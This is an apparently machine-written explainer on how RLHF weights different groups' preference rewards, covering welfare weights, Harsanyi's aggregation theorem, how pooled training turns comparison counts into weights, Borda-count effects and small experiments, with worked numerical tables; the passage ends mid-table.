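# How groups are weighted when their preference rewards are summed to train an AI model

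## Group rewards and the weighted sum

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models, especially the language models behind chat assistants, on people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Standard RLHF treats those judgements as though one person had made them all. But people disagree about what makes a good reply, so a developer who wants a single model for everyone has to decide how much each group's preferences should count. One approach is to represent each group's preferences with a numerical reward function, multiply each function by a weight, and train the model to maximise the sum. The developer can weight groups equally, by their share of the population, or by their share of the training data. These choices can produce different models even when nobody disputes what each group wants.

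### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with comparisons, in which a rater (a paid annotator, a volunteer or an ordinary user) reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better reply. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the rest of the process into two stages. The developer first fits a model of human rewards to the comparisons, then fine-tunes the language model with a reinforcement-learning algorithm so that its replies earn a high reward.

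The first stage produces a reward model, which gives each reply a number. Linking those numbers to the raters' choices takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and two replies y₁ and y₂, the chance that a rater prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two replies with the same reward each win half the time. A reply one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and a reply two points ahead wins about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the r that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. The formula uses only differences in reward, so adding 5 to every reply's reward doesn't change the predictions.

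In the second stage the developer adjusts the language model, which at this point goes by the name of policy and the symbol π. For each prompt, a policy is a probability distribution over possible replies. Training maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the first term is the average reward of the replies that the policy produces. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀: the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The problem has an exact solution, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use as the starting point of their analysis. The best policy gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β). With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a reply's odds by about 2.7. With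 β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the model gives the top-scoring reply almost every time unless a rival comes close. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, exploits this formula to skip the reward model and fit the policy straight to the comparisons.

### One reward for each group

All of this supposes a single r. Park and colleagues drop that supposition and let every rater have a reward function of their own. Few raters supply enough comparisons to pin such a function down, so Shirali and colleagues sort people into types whose members have similar rewards. The function for one such group is its group reward, r_g, and the training objective becomes

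maximise Σ_g w_g · E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The sum runs over the groups, and w_g is the welfare weight of group g, the weight the group is meant to have. Weights are normally zero or positive and add up to one. This total is only a convention, since doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β.

The weighted sum of the groups' average rewards equals the average of a single combined reward, r̄ = Σ_g w_g r_g, because averages add. A developer who knows the group rewards and has chosen the weights can therefore compute r̄ and run the second stage of RLHF unchanged. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which each person's utility is a linear function of fixed features of the reply. The combined utility then has the same form, and its coefficients are the weighted average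 of everyone's coefficients. When r̄ is the reward in the exact solution, each group multiplies the probability of a reply by e^(w_g r_g/β), so doubling a group's weight squares that group's factor.

In practice, developers seldom set the weights w_g explicitly. They use pooled training, which fits one reward model to all the comparisons without recording who made them, so the data determine the weights.

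The objective assumes one shared model because, as Shirali and colleagues note, a developer often cannot observe a user's type when the model is in use, and because a common standard may be preferable to personal ones on matters of truth or safety. A worst-group objective, also called maximin, maximises the reward of the group the model serves worst instead of the weighted sum. Group Robust Preference Optimization, described in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), similarly minimises the largest training loss of any group.

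### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The usual reason for adding the rewards up goes back to the economist John Harsanyi and his article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns prospects, which are lotteries over possible outcomes. The premises are these:

- Each individual's preferences between prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One can then give every outcome a utility number such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher probability-weighted average.
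- Society's preferences between prospects obey the same axioms.
- If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, society is indifferent between them too. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

These premises imply that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant: W = Σ_i w_i U_i + c. The setting suits language models because a policy is already a lottery over replies, and RLHF scores it by its expected reward.

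Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, derive the result using an example in which two people receive fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. An apple has utility a for Ann, and a strawberry has utility s for Bob. Society's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. The question is what utility society should assign to the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

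Suppose two lotteries are each settled by a fair coin. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, either Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has a 50% chance of an apple in both lotteries and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry in both, so each is indifferent between them. By Pareto indifference, society is indifferent too. Since society also obeys expected utility theory, half the value of "apple and strawberry" must equal half the value of "apple for Ann only" plus half the value of "strawberry for Bob only". Doubling both sides gives the value of the joint outcome as a·w + s·v, where w is the value society places on a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and v is the value it places on a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.

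Those two numbers are the weights, and the argument requires only that they add up to one. Setting w to 0.9 and v to 0.1 satisfies every premise, and so does setting both to 0.5. Harsanyi allowed, in a note to the 1955 article, that his postulates left room for other considerations to influence the relative weights. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) point out in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that under Pareto indifference alone, some weights may be zero or negative. A stronger Pareto condition, which requires society to prefer any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, makes them all positive.

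Equal weights require one more premise. d'Aspremont and Mongin add an anonymity axiom, under which society is indifferent when people merely swap utility levels. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality to the same effect. Both approaches assume that a unit of utility means the same for everyone. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the general point that the theorem cannot guarantee equal weights unless the scales of the utility functions are meaningful.

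Papers on RLHF often pass over this gap quickly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) presents utilitarian aggregation as a consequence of widely accepted axioms, then maximises the expected sum of users' utilities. Shirali and colleagues call the average across users the natural choice, arguing that any other weights would count people unequally and would need strong justification. That may well be right as ethics, but it is a premise about fairness between people that Harsanyi's axioms do not supply. It also does not support equal weights for groups, since groups differ in size.

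In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond to the economist Amartya Sen's objection that the theorem's utilities represent choices between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. The same doubt applies to rewards inferred from comparisons, which record what a rater picked. Fleurbaey and Mongin add assumptions that connect the utilities representing choices to well-being, but they acknowledge that the weights in the resulting sum still need not be equal.

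A second difficulty is that the theorem requires all individuals and society to use the same probabilities, and it fails when each person uses their own (*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, 2023). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also lists common beliefs among the theorem's requirements. Raters who disagree about a chat assistant's reply on vaccines or taxes may disagree about the facts as much as about values, and in that case the theorem gives less support to summing their rewards.

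Shirali and colleagues give another argument for the sum. Many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, and a sound way of combining the groups' rewards should rank the replies identically whichever of these functions the developer fitted. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum (plus a constant) meets this requirement, which rules out maximin. Like Harsanyi's theorem, the result determines the form of the objective but leaves the developer to choose the weights.

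### Three groups and three replies

A small example shows how much the weights matter. A developer has one prompt, three candidate replies (X, Y and Z), and users in three groups (A, B and C). Group B is 30% of the population but supplies 70% of the comparisons, which could happen if the developer recruits most of its raters in one place.

| Group | Share of population | Share of comparisons | Reward for X | Reward for Y | Reward for Z |
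|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 30% | 70% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a member of A prefers X to Y 88% of the time and X to Z 73% of the time. A member of C prefers X to Y half the time and prefers Z to either of them 88% of the time. In this example, a point of reward means the same thing in every group.

With population weights, the score of X is 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.2. The other scores are calculated the same way.

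| Weighting | Weights for A, B, C | Score of X | Score of Y | Score of Z | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | **1.2** | 0.6 | 1.1 | X |
| Data volume | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.4 | **1.4** | 1.1 | Y |
| Equal | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.67 | **1.33** | Z |

The group rewards are the same in all three rows. Only the weights differ, and each set of weights gives a different reply the highest weighted sum.

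The score of X is twice A's weight, the score of Y is twice B's weight, and the score of Z is one plus C's weight. Group A therefore gets its favourite only if its weight exceeds half of one plus C's weight, and the same threshold applies to B. When C has a weight of 0.1, the threshold is 0.55. A exceeds it when groups are weighted by population (0.6), and B exceeds it when they are weighted by data volume (0.7). With equal weights, the threshold rises to 0.67 and each group has only 0.33, so the compromise reply Z wins. The population result is the easiest of the three to overturn. If A's share fell from 60% to 54% and B's rose by the same amount, Z would overtake X.

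The penalty for moving away from the starting model softens these switches. If the starting model gives the three replies equal probability and β is 1, the trained model gives X, Y and Z about 41%, 22% and 37% of the time under population weights. Under data-volume weights the figures are 17%, 47% and 35%, and under equal weights they are 25%, 25% and 49%. With a smaller β, the trained model favours a single reply more strongly in each row of the table.

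Maximin also chooses Z here, because Z gives every group at least 1 while X and Y each leave two groups with 0. Its choice depends on where each group's zero is set, though. If we add 5 to all of B's and C's rewards, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the same comparisons and the weighted sums rank the replies in the same order. But maximin switches to X, because A now has the lowest reward whichever reply the model gives. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) explains that a sum requires comparing people's gains and losses, while maximin requires comparing their absolute levels of utility.

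In the example, the choice of weights decides the outcome, but real disagreements may be milder. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) asked small groups of people in Britain what they thought about political questions and had a language model draft statements that each group might endorse. A reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each draft, and a formula combined the predictions into one score. The researchers tried formulas ranging from the plain average to the agreement of the most dissenting member, and found no reliable difference in the average or the lowest rating that participants gave. But they kept people's weights equal, and the model was drafting statements meant to win broad agreement, so the test is weak evidence about prompts where every available reply disappoints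 some group.

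## How pooled training turns comparison counts into weights

In the three-group example, group B's favourite reply scored highest under data-volume weighting because B supplied 70% of the comparisons. A developer who uses pooled training ends up with roughly those weights without choosing them. This follows from arithmetic and holds for any dataset and any way of dividing raters into groups.

### The pooled loss, group by group

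Suppose a dataset holds N comparisons. In comparison i, the rater read prompt xᵢ, preferred reply yᵢ⁺ and rejected reply yᵢ⁻. The r that makes these choices most probable is the one that minimises the pooled loss:

L(r) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ).

Each comparison comes from one rater, and each rater belongs to one group, so the sum splits into a smaller sum for each group. Let N_g be the number of comparisons from group g. Multiplying and dividing each group's sum by N_g gives

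L(r) = Σ_g (N_g / N) · [ −(1/N_g) Σ_(i in g) log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) ) ].

The expression in square brackets is the loss the developer would minimise if g were the only group. Calling it L_g(r) leaves

L(r) = Σ_g (N_g / N) · L_g(r).

The group's training weight is the factor N_g / N, which is its share of the comparisons. This identity is exact. It applies to direct preference optimisation too, because that method also averages a loss over comparisons.

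A single pair of replies shows what the weights do. Let d be the reward of X minus the reward of Y, and let p_g be the chance that a member of group g prefers X. The derivative of the group's loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p_g, so each group pulls the model's prediction towards its own p_g, with a force proportional to its training weight. The pulls balance when

σ(d) = Σ_g (N_g / N) · p_g.

In the example, members of A prefer X to Y 88% of the time, members of B 12% and members of C 50%. If every group rates this pair in proportion to its total number of comparisons, the pooled model predicts that X wins 0.2 × 88% + 0.7 × 12% + 0.1 × 50% = 31% of the time, and it gives Y the higher reward. With population weights, the figure would be 61%, and X would have the higher reward.

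In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) derive the same result in general form. With unlimited data, the best pooled model predicts the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by how often each group supplies feedback. Averaging probabilities instead of rewards distorts the result further. They also claim that the distance between the pooled reward and a group's own reward has a lower bound that grows with the weighted average of the group's differences from all the groups. The claim holds for two groups but can fail with three, because groups on opposite sides may cancel out. If A and B had equal weights in the example, the pooled model would predict that X beats Y half the time, which is exactly C's view, although A and B both differ sharply from C.

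### Raters times comparisons per rater

A group's comparison count is the number of raters recruited from it, n_g, multiplied by the average number of comparisons each of them makes, m_g. The training weight is therefore

N_g / N = n_g · m_g / Σ_h n_h · m_h,

where the sum in the denominator runs over all groups.

The example's shares of 20%, 70% and 10% could arise if the developer recruits 100 raters, with 40 from A, 50 from B and 10 from C. Members of A make 50 comparisons each, members of B make 140 and members of C make 100, so the groups contribute 2,000, 7,000 and 1,000 comparisons. If everyone had made 100 comparisons, the weights would have matched the groups' shares of raters, at 40%, 50% and 10%, and the compromise reply Z would have had the highest weighted sum instead of Y.

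Several ordinary decisions can change either factor. The table shows two groups of equal size in the population, with one thing changed at a time.

| What differs | First group | Second group | First group's training weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 raters, 100 comparisons each | 50 raters, 100 comparisons each | 50% |
| Recruitment | 75 raters | 25 raters | 75% |
| Speed | 12 comparisons an hour | 8 comparisons an hour | 60% |
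| Hourly pay, with equal budgets | $28 | $90 | 76% |
| Language | 3,000 prompts it can read | 1,000 prompts it can read | 75% |

The two pay rates come from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), in which Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a dataset called Community Alignment for Meta. They paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. With equal budgets, a group paid $28 an hour would supply about three times as many hours of rating as a group paid $90. None of these decisions looks like a judgement about whose preferences matter more, and a project manager may make all of them based on cost.

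Quality control also affects the count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether raters' answers reflect real preferences, removed the raters whose answers were least consistent. This flipped the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers regard such answers as at least partly noise, and they may be right to remove them. But if one group gives inconsistent answers more often than another, for instance because its members are working in a second language, such a filter also reduces that group's weight.

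### When the weights make no difference

Unequal training weights do no harm when the groups agree. If the same reward function minimises every group's loss, it also minimises any weighted sum of those losses. Groups probably agree on many ordinary comparisons, such as those between a correct answer and a wrong one. Even on contested questions, they can differ less than one might expect. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) asked 1,000 raters whether a moderator should treat two online comments alike, and trained separate models on the answers of different demographic groups. Opinions varied with age, politics and education, but a model trained on one group's answers did not usually predict that group better than models trained on other groups.

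The weights are also harmless if the developer wants population weights and n_g · m_g is proportional to each group's size. Representative recruitment isn't enough for this when some raters label many more pairs than others. Lerner and colleagues held m_g constant by giving every rater 20 pairs of comments, partly because an earlier dataset had let people label as many pairs as they liked, so a few active raters could have supplied most of the labels. Even a perfectly representative sample would give the wrong weights for a developer who wants groups of unequal size to count equally.

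In the third case, groups rate different prompts. The pooled loss is also a sum over prompts, so a group's weight on any one prompt is its share of the comparisons on that prompt. If only Hindi speakers rate Hindi prompts, their share there is 100%, even if they supply 2% of the dataset. A reward model flexible enough to treat every prompt separately could then fit each group without compromise.

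Real reward models fall short of this because they have to generalise from the prompts in the dataset to new ones. Zhang and colleagues report that a single person rated each prompt in two datasets, Anthropic's HH and PRISM, so groups in those datasets never disagree about the same comparison. Their preferences still compete, because the reward model uses one person's judgement on a question about grief to score replies to the next user who asks something similar. A small group also gives the model fewer examples to learn from, so its preferences are harder to estimate even on prompts that nobody else rates.

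### Who supplies the comparisons

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) reports that most AI providers depend heavily on RLHF, that they disclose little about the process, and that the data often come from crowdworkers, technology workers and university students. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025) repeats earlier accounts in which about half of OpenAI's crowdworkers were Filipino or Bangladeshi, many aged 25 to 34, and Anthropic's were largely white. These figures describe raters rather than comparisons, so they give only the first factor of the training weight.

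*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic recruited US-based workers through Mechanical Turk and others through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers produced comparisons much faster and supplied about 80% of the datasets, while Upwork made it easier to pay by the hour instead of by the task. Roughly 20 workers accounted for about 80% of the data. A group that included three typical workers from those 20 would have had a weight of about 12%, whatever its size in the population. The researchers chose whom to keep working with mainly by how sophisticated and varied their dialogues were, which may favour some groups over others.

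More recent datasets spread the work more evenly, though some raters still contribute far more than others. The table uses the totals Zhang and colleagues report for three open datasets and shows what would happen if a developer merged them.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Share of raters after merging | Share of comparisons after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 2% | 39% |
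| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 29% | 6% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 69% | 54% |

If the HH and PRISM datasets were merged, an average HH rater would have about 80 times the weight of an average PRISM rater. Such a merger is realistic, since *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes two recent datasets built by combining existing ones. It also mentions datasets in which GPT-4 was the rater. In a merged pool, a language model's judgement counts the same as a person's.

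The composition of the raters varies too. PRISM has English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries. Community Alignment has raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are in languages other than English. Zhang and colleagues also built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, but these contain only 2,215 of the 3,603 raters, so a developer who trains on the full dataset loses that balance. Raters who share a native language can still be a narrow sample. The raters for *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural awareness, were native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but all except five Japanese workers who had lived abroad were international college students.

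Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA give the most detailed breakdown of raters by country. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions contributed to their 40,476-sample dataset, HelpSteer3. Americans made up 57.3% of raters for general tasks and 58.9% for science and mathematics. For coding tasks, the largest groups were Americans (25.3%), Indians (19.9%) and Egyptians (15.4%). In the multilingual part, 12.9% of raters were in China and 5.6% in the United States. Wang and colleagues don't report how many samples each country's raters judged. If raters within each part contributed equally, Americans would have about 40% of the weight in the whole dataset and Indians about 6%, compared with roughly 4% and 18% of the world's population.

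Wang and colleagues took their multilingual prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered before April 2023. They kept the languages in roughly the same proportions as in ShareGPT, and those proportions set each language's weight. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part and Indonesian 2.1%, while Hindi is not among the 13 languages. Raters working on the other parts had to skip any task that was substantially in another language.

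Processing then changed the mix again. Three to five people judged each sample, and the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, dropping the sample if even those differed widely. This removes careless work, but it also tends to remove lone dissenters, and members of small groups are more likely to be lone dissenters. Samples whose averaged judgement was a tie stayed in the published dataset but were not used to train the reward model. Judgements in the multilingual part clustered around a tie, while those in the other parts clustered around a clear preference. The multilingual part makes up 19.9% of the samples, so its training weight was probably lower than that.

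A comparison can count towards a group's weight without giving the reward model any information about what the group wants. Zhang and colleagues had 21 language models answer 60 everyday prompts and rated the replies on two scales from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's values. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security, so raters who wanted such a reply could not choose one. To test the effect on training, the researchers used a GPT-4o judge to label replies to PRISM's prompts according to a single target value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets of replies beat their original versions at expressing that value about as often as expected by chance. When the sets instead came from asking one model to write four replies that represented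 diverse values, the win rates rose to around 70–90%.

### Feedback from users

Companies also collect comparisons from their own users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows two replies and asks which is better. Lodoen and Orchard presume that these choices train later reward models. For these comparisons, n_g is the number of users from a group who answer such requests, and m_g depends on how often they use the product, so the weights depend on usage rather than recruitment.

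Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, set out how this feedback differs from paid rating. Users judge replies to their own questions, which they understand better than a hired rater would. But nobody checks their work, and they have no particular reason to choose carefully. Test questions with known answers, a common check on paid raters, don't suit this setting, because the platform doesn't control what users ask. Cai and Li model the problem by giving each user an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If attentive people would choose the first reply with probability p, this user chooses it with probability

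1/2 + η · (p − 1/2).

At η = 1 the user chooses like an attentive person, and at η = 0 the choice is a coin toss.

Under this formula, carelessness reduces a group's influence on the pooled prediction. Suppose two groups each supply half the comparisons, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second really prefer reply X. If everyone pays full attention, the pooled prediction for X is 50%. If the first group's attentiveness is only 0.4, its members choose X 62% of the time, and the pooled prediction drops to 41%. The first group still has half the training weight, but it moves the prediction away from 50% only as much as a fully attentive group with the same preferences and 20% of the comparisons would.

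Cai and Li propose to find careless users by generating one reply with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. Attentive users should pick the stronger model's reply more often, and the method keeps only their comparisons. The main analysis assumes that the stronger model's true win rate is the same for every user. If one group likes the weaker model's style just as much, its members' choices look the same as random ones, and the filter removes their comparisons. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into clusters when the assumption fails, which would help as long as the clusters match the groups.

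### Experiments that vary the mix

Two sets of experiments look at what pooled training does to groups with known preferences. In the first, a small test from 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model, on film reviews. A sentiment classifier chose the more positive text for a majority group, which supplied 80% of the data, and a length rule chose the shorter text for a minority. After pooled training, the model wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted. The two preferences didn't strictly conflict, since a model trained with the researchers' worst-group objective wrote text that was both positive and short. However, the test used only one mix, so it can't show how much of the neglect came from the 80/20 split and how much came from other possible causes, such as sentiment being easier to learn than brevity.

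The larger test varied the ratio of users in the two groups. It used Tulu2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the raters by following written instructions about what to prefer. For each ratio, the researchers fitted one reward model to the pooled comparisons and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last two columns of the table average the groups' accuracies, one with equal weights and the other weighted by the training mix. Chakraborty and colleagues report the equal average, and the other is calculated from their figures.

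| Ratio of majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average, groups equal | Average, groups by training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

The minority's accuracy falls by about 22 points when the ratio between the groups goes from 1:1 to 2:1, but by only another 7 points from 2:1 to 10:1. The balance equation suggests why. Accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher reward, and when two groups hold opposite and equally strong preferences, that is the reply preferred by the group that supplies more than half the comparisons. Beyond that point, extra majority data makes the prediction more confident without changing the order of the replies.

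As the last column shows, a developer who tests the reward model on held-out comparisons with the same mix as the training data would see about 69% accuracy at both 1:1 and 10:1, and so would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained the language model on the pooled rewards and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's on 50 test prompts. Across three pairs of groups, the minority's win rate fell from 52–54% at 1:1 to 45–46% at 10:1, so by the minority's standards training had made the model slightly worse. The majority's win rate stayed at 54–56%. If each figure rests on 50 judgements, its standard error is about 7 points, so the similar drop in all three pairs is more convincing than any single figure. Training with the worst-group objective gave the minorities win rates of 56–60%.

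The second experiment is much smaller. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 raters, who made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. One group of 20 raters preferred concise replies of 20–35 words, another detailed replies of 60–90 words, and a third technical or formal replies of 40–60 words. Raters followed their group's preference 80–85% of the time. The researchers fitted a simple reward model to three-quarters of the raters and tested it on the rest. They compared it with a method that sorts comparisons into three clusters and fits a separate reward model to each.

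The pooled model correctly predicted 46.9% of the test choices overall, and 41.2%, 56.2% and 40.3% in the three groups. Separate models raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest accuracy from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that averaging lets majority preferences dominate.

The design doesn't support that explanation. All three groups have 20 raters with similar workloads, so each has a training weight of about one third, even though the results table labels one group the majority. The label may refer to the inferred clusters, but the paper doesn't report their sizes. Random guessing would also get 50% right, so the pooled model had learned nothing useful overall. The test set is small, at about 240 comparisons, so each group's accuracy has a standard error of around 5 points. The simulation does show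 that a single simple reward model can fail when groups want incompatible things, even if their weights are equal, but it provides little evidence about the effect of comparison counts.

Both experiments used simulated raters. The researchers decided in advance how far apart the groups were and how uniform each group was, so the results can't show how much real groups lose under pooled training. GPT-4 instructed to prefer one style is likely to give more uniform preferences than a real group of people, whose preferences overlap with those of other groups on most questions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found such overlap in the written wishes of PRISM's 1,500 raters: 49% asked for truthfulness, but fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value, and people who agreed on truthfulness meant different things by it. Simulated raters also don't change the groups' weights the way real raters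 do, by quitting, speeding up when the pay changes or skipping prompts in a language they can't read.

Researchers could now run the missing test on real people's comparisons by resampling the raters in Community Alignment at different group ratios and measuring how much each group loses. At least ten raters judged each of its 2,582 prompts, and the dataset records who made each comparison.

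## Why the pooled reward is not an average of the group rewards

A pooled reward model can rank replies differently from the weighted sum of group rewards, even when each group's share of the comparisons equals its intended welfare weight. Pooled training averages the groups' choice probabilities, and a probability doesn't grow in proportion to the reward difference behind it. A group with strong preferences therefore gets less influence than the weighted sum would give it.

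### Averaging probabilities instead of rewards

In a special case of an example from *The Sign Estimator*, 70% of people prefer the first of two replies by 1 point of reward and 30% prefer the second by 4 points. The average reward difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the second reply has the higher average reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a member of the majority picks the first reply 73.1% of the time and a member of the minority picks it 1.8% of the time. If everyone supplies equally many comparisons, the first reply wins 0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 1.8% = 51.7% of them. The pooled model matches this win rate with a reward difference of ln(0.517 / 0.483) = +0.07, so it ranks the first reply higher.

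The reversal happens because the logistic curve flattens out. In the table, the 70/30 split and the majority's 1-point preference stay fixed, and only the strength of the minority's preference for the second reply varies.

| Minority's preference | Average reward difference | Win rate of first reply | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | +0.4 | 59.2% | +0.37 |
| 2 points | +0.1 | 54.8% | +0.19 |
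| 4 points | −0.5 | 51.7% | +0.07 |
| 8 points | −1.7 | 51.2% | +0.05 |
| 16 points | −4.1 | 51.2% | +0.05 |

At 4 points, the minority already picks the second reply almost every time, so a stronger preference would barely change the data. If the majority has a 1-point preference and supplies more than 68.4% of the comparisons, the pooled reward favors the majority's reply however strong the minority's preference is. Reinforcement learning then amplifies the error. With β = 0.1, training on the pooled reward doubles the odds of the first reply, while training on the true average would divide them by about 150.

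The three-group example from earlier doesn't show this problem. Pooled training and the weighted sum both pick Y under data-volume weights, and they also agree under population and equal weights. They agree because groups A and B feel about equally strongly. For any single pair of replies, if everyone's preference is equally strong, the side with more weight wins under both kinds of averaging. If A's reward for X were 12 instead of 2, the weighted sum for X would rise to 2.4, above Y's 1.4, but the pooled model would still rank X last.

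### The Borda count

With three or more replies, a single set of rewards usually can't reproduce every win rate in a mixed population. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted model does instead. They prove that it orders replies by their Borda count, the average chance that a reply beats an alternative:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives y′ of P(y over y′).

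At the best-fitting r, the model's predicted average win rate for each reply matches the rate in the data, though its predictions for individual pairs may not. A reply's predicted average win rate rises with its reward, so a reply with a higher Borda count must have a higher fitted reward. The proof assumes unlimited data, random pairs of replies and a reward model flexible enough to give every reply its own number.

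In the three-group example with data-volume weights, Y wins 63% of its comparisons with the other two replies, Z wins 54% and X wins 33%. The weighted sums are in the same order, with 1.4 for Y, 1.1 for Z and 0.4 for X.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a formula for the case where each person always picks the reply they like better. A reply's Borda count is then the average, across people, of the share of replies that each person ranks below it. Pooled training therefore replaces each person's reward for a reply with the reply's percentile in that person's ranking. Someone who only slightly prefers their top reply and someone who badly needs theirs both contribute a percentile near 100.

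Their main example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Low-income students gain a great deal from the information, and the others lose little by reading it, so mentioning the grant gives the higher average reward. But most comparisons favour answers that leave it out, because the high-income majority mildly prefers them, and training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less.

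Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the pooled model can misorder replies even when most raters in every pair choose the one with the higher average reward. In their small simulation, each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility equals a. From 0.8 upwards, half the population gets 2a and the other half gets 0, so the average utility is still a. However, the Borda count drops from 0.90 to 0.45 as a crosses 0.8. Ordinary reward fitting closely followed the Borda count rather than the average.

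Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, and pooled training has the same problem. In the three-group example with data-volume weights, members of A like X best and Y least, but X has no chance of winning. Suppose they always choose Z when it appears, even against X, and always choose X over Y. Z's average win rate rises to 64% and Y's falls to 60%. Group A, which supplies 20% of the comparisons, has replaced its least preferred reply with its second choice as the top-scoring reply.

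### Which replies the raters compared

The Borda count compares each reply with the alternatives in the dataset, so it can change when the alternatives change, even if nobody's preferences do. Shirali and colleagues show this with two groups of equal size, A and B, and three replies.

| Group | Reward for reply 1 | Reward for reply 2 | Reward for reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
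| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

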